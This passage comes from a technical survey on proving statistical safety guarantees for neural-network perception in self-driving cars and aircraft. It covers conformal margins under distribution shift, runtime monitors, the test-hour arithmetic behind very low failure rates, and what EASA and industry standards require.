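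Σ w(xᵢ), over images with error at most m ≥ (1 − ε) · [ Σ w(xᵢ), over all calibration images + w(x) ].

The method was tested on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits of the data. Average coverage with ordinary margins was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial shift in two of the five input variables. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with exact weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The weights can be estimated by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires no labels for the quantity being predicted. An input's weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the input is new.

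Five numbers are much easier to compare than two sets of images. Even in this small example, one type of classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new. That would have made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped the classifier's probabilities at 0.99. If the old data contain no snow, a classifier can identify every snowy image as new, and we can't learn how the network performs in snow by reweighting summer images. The method would also fail with a new lens, because the same image would then correspond to a different distance.

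Large weights are a problem even when they are correct. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 99%, an image with a weight above about 10 gets an infinite margin. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), which derives nested guarantees for weighted margins, gives an example where the weight is about 21 for a rare group of inputs and 0.99 for all others. In bounds that depend on the largest weight, the calibration set counts as about 21 times smaller. These weights imply that the group makes up about 0.05% of the old inputs and 1% of the new ones. The usual formula for effective sample size gives a reduction of only a sixth, so much of the apparent loss of data comes from the bound.

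### Allowing for any shift up to a stated size

Distributionally robust methods need no weights. The team states how large a shift may be, and the margin covers every shift up to that size. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the size by two numbers. A fraction ρ of cases may change arbitrarily, and the error in every other case may grow by at most d. If Q(p) is the value that a fraction p of the old errors do not exceed, the worst-case margin is

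Q(1 − ε + ρ) + d.

The fraction ρ raises the level because every case in that fraction could move beyond the margin. Suppose a distance estimate has normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of one metre, the target is 90%, and any error may grow by 0.2 metres.

| Fraction of cases that may change arbitrarily | Margin |
|---|---|
| No shift of either kind | 1.64 m |
| 2% | 1.95 m |
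| 5% | 2.16 m |
| 9% | 2.78 m |
| 10% or more | No finite margin |

If the team kept the margin of 1.64 metres and 5% of cases changed, coverage could fall to 80%. Widening the margin by about a third would prevent this. Stronger claims are much harder to protect, because ρ, the fraction of cases that change, must be smaller than the permitted miss rate. For a miss rate of one in 1,000, the method can allow arbitrary changes in fewer than one case in 1,000, and almost any change of season would exceed that limit.

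Other measures of shift lead to similar rules. *Robust Validation* (2020) uses f-divergences, a family of measures based on the ratio between two distributions. It shows that the worst-case margin is an ordinary quantile of the old errors, taken at a higher level. That level depends on the target and the size of the shift, but not on the errors. According to Aolaritei and colleagues, this approach only covers new distributions whose possible cases were all possible under the old one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust margins to motion planning. For total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, its correction amounts to raising the target by the size of the shift, as in the formula above with d = 0.

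The team still has to know ρ and d. Measuring them requires labelled data from the new environment, and a team with enough labels could recalibrate directly. It could instead compare many past environments and use the largest shift it found. By the zero-failure rule, claiming with 95% confidence that at most 5% of future environments will have a larger shift takes 59 independently chosen environments, even if the team could measure each shift exactly. Perhaps the most honest way to use the formula is to start from the error the controller can tolerate and calculate how much change that allows. If the controller can tolerate an error of 2.78 metres, the team can report that the 90% claim still holds when up to 9% of cases change arbitrarily, and let others judge whether that is enough.

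A team with an interval model can make a similar allowance by widening every interval. Scarbro and Mangal regard deployment shift as unavoidable because finite data never give exactly the right probabilities. Confidence intervals cover this sampling error, but not a change in the probabilities themselves, such as when fog arrives. In the braking-car cell, allowing for another 5 percentage points of misses raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 12.7% to 17.7%. If the bounds for the next cells stay the same, the safety bound for that cell falls from 97.0% to 96.0%. The allowance can be larger than the miss rate without making the bound useless, because the model calculates the consequences of each miss. The bounds for the other cells would also fall, so the loss over a whole run could be much larger.

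### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car could also check each image while driving and switch to a safe action, such as stopping, if the image is unlike its data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews such detectors, along with monitors that track gradual changes over many inputs. It adds that after a shift, engineers must update the documented operating conditions and the safety evidence that relies on them.

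In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran aim to bound a detector's errors. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, so that the numbers for familiar images follow a bell-shaped distribution. They then use a conformal rule to mark a region of these numbers as familiar. The intended guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples drawn for the test, the detector has at most an ε chance of accepting an unfamiliar image as familiar.

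Testing directly whether the detector catches unfamiliar images would require random samples of such images. Prashant and Easwaran call that infeasible and instead draw samples from the distribution that the autoencoder learned from familiar images. They count how often these samples fall outside the familiar region and calculate ε from the count. But this count measures the detector's false-alarm rate, which is how often it rejects familiar inputs. A detector that accepted every image would have a count of zero, even though it would miss every unfamiliar image.

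The probability that an accepted image is unfamiliar depends on how common unfamiliar images are and what fraction of them the detector catches. Suppose the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. If 1% of all images are unfamiliar and it catches 90% of those, about 0.1% of accepted images are unfamiliar. If half of all images are unfamiliar and it catches none, the figure is 51%. Samples from the familiar distribution look the same in both cases, so a bound based only on those samples cannot distinguish the two cases.

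A team can bound the miss rate for a particular kind of unfamiliar input, such as fog, by collecting independent images of it, counting how many the detector accepts, and calculating a Clopper–Pearson limit. That limit applies to the kind of fog in the sample. Unfamiliar inputs in general have no distribution to sample from. Any detector that accepts some images would fail completely in an environment made up of images that it accepts but the perception network misreads.

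The fallback also needs its own safety argument, which cannot rely on the perception that is now in doubt. For example, the proof for the runtime correction by Miao and colleagues assumes that states can be ranked by risk, so that an action that keeps the car safe in one state also does so in any less risky state. Braking for an obstacle at an uncertain distance fits this assumption, but swerving does not if the car cannot tell which side the obstacle is on. The proof also requires the network to satisfy its perception contract in the new environment, so checking for a shift is still necessary.

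### Monitoring the guarantee during a run

A monitor can test a condition of the safety proof directly, without deciding whether each image is familiar. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a function B that assigns a non-negative number to every state. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. The probability that a run ever becomes unsafe is then at most the starting value of B, so it is at most 2% if B starts at 0.02. When B is learned from data, a change in the environment can make its expected value rise.

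The monitor treats each step as a bet against the certificate. It starts with a capital of 1 and after each step multiplies this by

1 + λ · (change in B),

where it sets the stake λ before the step and keeps it small enough that the capital never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, no way of choosing the stakes makes the capital grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% per run, even though the monitor checks after every step. No union bound over time steps is necessary.

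The stake affects how soon the alarm sounds. With λ = 1/B, the capital equals B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.02, the alarm sounds when B reaches 0.4, but if B starts at 0.1, it sounds only when B reaches 2, where the certificate no longer gives any protection. Cao and colleagues instead adapt the stake to recent changes in B and stop betting while B has been falling. They report that this can improve detection, but do not prove that it always gives an earlier alarm.

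They also vary the threshold during a run. By default it starts at about 55 times its final value, which avoids alarms over brief disturbances early on. A lower initial threshold detects problems sooner but weakens the false-alarm guarantee. They prove that no threshold fixed in advance can avoid this trade-off for every betting process.

Combining the monitors with a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs in a test with a robot policy that turns images and instructions into actions. Evaluating B and updating the monitors took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average. However, the theory limits only false alarms. Cao and colleagues state that a run can approach an unsafe state without an alarm if the changes in B remain consistent with the certificate. The theory also assumes that the monitor observes the true state. If the monitor instead uses the camera network's estimates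 and the network starts to overestimate distances, the computed value of B may be low while the car approaches an obstacle. An independent distance sensor would help, at least during testing.

Even a correct alarm takes time to trigger. If every step multiplied the capital by 1.1, it would reach 20 after 32 steps. At ten steps per second and 20 metres per second, the car would travel 64 metres before the alarm. A 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm in each run would also allow an average of up to 500 false alarms a day in a fleet that makes 10,000 daily runs. To keep the chance of even one false alarm a day below 5%, the manufacturer could divide the 5% among the day's runs. This would raise the threshold from 20 to 200,000, and the alarm would take 129 steps, during which the car would travel about 258 metres.

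## How much data does a strong guarantee need, and what do safety authorities ask for?

Most of the examples so far have used error rates of about one in 1,000. For equipment whose failure could bring down an airliner, the traditional requirement is less than one failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such requirements prompted their work on what testing can show.

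### Three billion hours

To count in hours instead of images, a team can treat failures as random events with a constant rate of ε per hour. The probability of T hours without a failure is then e^(−εT), so the zero-failure rule becomes

T ≥ ln(1/α) / ε.

For α = 0.05, this is about 3/ε. The table shows how many failure-free hours a team needs to rule out a given rate.

| Rate to rule out | α = 0.05 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.000001 |
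|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 690,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 69 million | 140 million |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 6.9 billion | 14 billion |

Reducing α by a factor of 50,000 makes the test less than five times as long, but reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes it 100 times as long. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so 10,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years. All the cars would have to run the same network throughout, because a new version could fail in new ways.

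As with images, a system can meet the requirement and still fail the test. To have a 90% chance of running for 3 billion hours without a failure, it would need a true failure rate about 28 times lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this kind of calculation for road traffic in *Driving to safety*, where the target is easier. People in the United States drive roughly 100 million miles per road death. At 30 miles per hour, that is a death rate about 300 times higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse takes about 300 million miles without a death. Showing that they do better takes much more driving. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a team would need about 7 billion miles for an even chance of proving any improvement, and the cars would cause about 54 deaths over that distance.

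Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating safety by test-driving would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argue that the strictest requirements for software in general are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A Bayesian calculation doesn't help without a strong prior belief. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for T hours without failure has a probability of T/(T + s) of running for another s hours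 without failure. After 100,000 failure-free hours, the chance of completing another 100,000 is therefore only one half.

### Redundancy and the square root

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, proposes combining several sensing systems. It introduces PAC sensing, which requires only that perception errors rarely make the car choose a substantially worse action. According to the paper, a manufacturer that fuses the systems in a suitable way can validate them with a very reasonable amount of recorded data.

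Two independent systems need less test data because each only has to meet the square root of the target failure probability. Suppose a car crashes only if its camera system and its radar system both fail in the same hour. If each fails with probability p per hour and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². For a target of 10⁻⁹, p can be as high as 0.000032, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 95,000 failure-free hours for each system instead of 3 billion.

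But the team makes two claims, so it has to divide α between them. With 0.025 for each, the requirement rises to about 117,000 hours. The team can test both systems on the same drives, so 100 cars driving 12 hours a day would finish in a little over three months.

A car with two systems must also brake whenever either one reports an obstacle, so it brakes for the false alarms of both. Three systems with a majority vote avoid this, but any of the three pairs can fail together. Each system then needs a failure rate below 0.000018 per hour, and showing this takes about 224,000 hours of data with α divided by three.

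These figures hold only if the systems fail independently, and separate hardware does not ensure that. Suppose fog is present in 1% of hours, and each system fails in one foggy hour in 1,000 but never in clear weather. Each then fails at an average rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so under independence both would fail together at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰. The true rate is 10⁻⁸, a hundred times as high, even if the systems fail independently of each other within the fog. A cause that makes both systems fail would be worse still, even if it accounted for only 1% of each system's failures. At the permitted failure rate of 0.000032, that cause alone would produce over 300 times as many joint failures as the target allows.

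To confirm independence by observation, the team would have to show that when the camera fails, the radar also fails in fewer than one case in 32,000. This takes about 95,000 camera failures with no radar failure during any of them. At one camera failure per 32,000 hours, collecting them would take 3 billion hours of driving, which redundancy was supposed to avoid.

A weaker assumption still saves a lot of data. If joint failures are at most 100 times as frequent as under independence, each system needs ten times as many hours, or about a million. The team must then justify the factor of 100 with engineering arguments, such as the different physics of cameras and radar. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using different versions of a program improves reliability to some extent, but no agreement beyond that.

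### Starting from prior evidence

Before a team tests a car on the road, it already has some confidence in the car from design reviews, simulation and earlier models, which it could combine with the results of its test drives. Conservative Bayesian inference does this by using the most pessimistic prior that fits the team's stated confidence, as in the calculations by Bishop and colleagues.

Suppose a team has confidence c, before any driving, that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁹. The most pessimistic prior puts probability c on a rate of exactly 10⁻¹⁰ and the rest on a rate just above 10⁻⁹. After T hours without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

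c·e^(−gT) / [ c·e^(−gT) + (1 − c)·e^(−εT) ], with g = 10⁻¹⁰ and ε = 10⁻⁹.

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives the following test lengths.

| Prior confidence c | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | none |

The test becomes practical only when the team is already almost as confident as it wants to be. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of system safety engineers in December 2025, reports the same difficulty. Its author and his colleagues had studied Kalra and Paddock's problem by asking how much driving can add to an existing claim. He considers this more realistic than considering only the miles, but writes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

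### Tolerating errors and simulating hours

Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* that sensing failures must be judged in the context of the whole car. A safety model, such as a rule for keeping a safe distance, determines whether a failure matters. For example, overlooking a van parked on the far side of the road may not change what the car needs to do.

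Suppose the team can prove that at most one in 1,000 perception failures of a certain kind leads to a crash. The network can then average one such failure per million hours instead of one per billion, and the test takes 3 million hours. Confirming the factor of 1,000 by driving would again take 3 billion hours, because the team would need to observe 2,995 failures without a crash. But the team can calculate this factor from the controller and the car's dynamics, as in an interval model, which it can't do for the independence of two sensors. The calculation reduces the testing needed if the dynamics are correct and the model accounts for errors that persist from one image to the next.

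Simulation is a direct way to accumulate the required hours. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note that simulation is cheap, it can produce rare weather, and simulated crashes hurt nobody. They also warn that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily realistic, and that developers must argue rigorously that they have closed the gap between simulated and real data.

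This argument is hard to make for very low failure rates. If a fraction d of real hours contain something that the simulator never produces, and the car fails in all of them, its real failure rate is higher than its simulated rate by d. A claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore requires d to be below 10⁻⁹, and checking this with real data would take another 3 billion hours.

Simulation is more useful for a known rare situation. If fleet records show that a child runs out from behind a parked car once in a million hours, a self-driving car can fail in one of every 1,000 such encounters and still meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for that hazard. By the zero-failure rule, 2,995 simulated encounters without a failure are enough. The encounters must be realistic, and the team needs a reliable estimate of how often they happen on the road. This method tests only the hazards the team has listed,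 and their targets must add up to no more than the total allowed.

### What aviation authorities ask for

According to the second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, aviation engineers do not normally put a number on software reliability. They calculate failure probabilities for hardware, but for software they follow a strict development process and use the system's architecture to limit the effect of remaining errors. For a learned component, EASA expects a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode whenever the safety assessment is quantitative. A neural network may therefore have to meet a numerical requirement that conventional flight software does not.

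One objective, LM-04, requires applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA defines the generalisation gap G as the difference between a network's error during development and its error in operation. The bound has the form

Pr over D ( G < ε ) > 1 − δ,

where the probability is over possible datasets of a fixed size, so δ has the same role as α. Another objective, LM-14, requires applicants to verify the bound on test data. EASA warns that if the test reveals a problem and the developers change the network, they may need a new, independent test set.

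The concept paper's example of such a bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, which measures how flexibly a family of networks can label data:

G < √( [ d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / n ).

For a dimension of one million and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point takes about 124 billion training images. For a fixed network, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the same gap with about 18,400 held-out images. EASA's concept paper cites the report from "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks", the agency's joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean, and says that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. Until tighter bounds exist, it suggests using bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set.

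For the safety assessment, EASA's concept paper allows an applicant to estimate a failure probability by adding the generalisation gap from these bounds to the error measured in development, if that error reflects the hazard. EASA says applicants should take into account that such errors are averages. It doesn't explain there what to do with δ, and it says in a footnote that the relation between probability in machine learning and in safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

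EASA's framework therefore allows for the outer probability of a nested guarantee, but applies it to the network's error rather than to the safety of a run. This does not mean that EASA accepts the nested guarantee of Peper and colleagues as proof that an aircraft meets a required failure rate. EASA will also initially reject learned components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment, which cover the most severe failures, so the question of showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour does not yet arise.

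If it did, the amount of data needed would depend heavily on how the authority treated α. If it kept α separate as a confidence level, 3 billion hours would be enough for α = 0.05. It could instead add α to the failure rate and limit the sum to 10⁻⁹. A team that allotted half of that to each would need about 43 billion hours. A requirement for a conservative estimate doesn't settle how to treat α unless it also states the confidence required.

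The rules are still developing. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) lists a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, and a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026. According to EASA's announcement, the third issue adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers advanced automation, where a human may be remote or absent. The conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verify generalisation and robustness, but it does not tie that question to a confidence level or failure rate.

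Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027.

### Standards for road vehicles

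Traditional functional safety standards deal with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault, but a network can miss a pedestrian while working exactly as its developers built it. Bensalem and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which arises from limited performance or an incomplete specification. ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Both are voluntary documents that help a manufacturer build its safety case, and following them does not mean that an authority has accepted a particular α and β.

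Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that guidelines and standards offered only high-level principles and left concrete methods open to interpretation. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, is more specific about testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

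### Can any of this count as a provable guarantee?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned components. Formal verification tools cannot handle networks of realistic size. Testing tools often measure how many of a network's neurons the test images activate, but this number correlates only weakly with finding faults. An assessor can argue that some conventional software may contain no faults, but this argument is not credible for neural networks because their failures are too easy to find. The uncertain environment also rules out an absolute guarantee.

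Bensalem and colleagues consider a statistical guarantee achievable for a network with a runtime monitor, with an error of at most ε and a confidence of at least 1 − δ. The monitor groups recorded examples into boxes according to the network's internal activity. It accepts a decision that falls in a box of good examples and rejects one that falls in a box of bad examples. One bound limits the error rate within each box, and another concerns how often future inputs fall inside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work.

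For accepted inputs, the guarantees for individual boxes are easy to combine if the team tests the finished boxes on fresh, independent data. If every box has an error rate of at most ε, so does any mixture of them, and the union bound adds up the values of δ. With 1,000 boxes, ε = 0.001 per image and an overall δ of 0.05, the team needs about 9,900 images without an error in each box, or 9.9 million in total. If the mix of inputs stays the same, the team can test all accepted inputs together and needs only 2,995 images without an error. Rejected inputs still need a safe fallback, and a monitor that rejects everything satisfies the bound but is useless.

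Bensalem and colleagues also want a formal way to carry statistical guarantees from the component to the whole system. The theorem by Peper and colleagues, published two years later, provides one. It allows for a network that makes mistakes, so it still holds when failures are easy to find. But easily found failures are a reason not to use it where somebody might deliberately search for them. An attacker who puts a misleading sticker on a road sign is not drawing images at random from the environment that supplied the data, so neither α nor β limits how often the attack succeeds.
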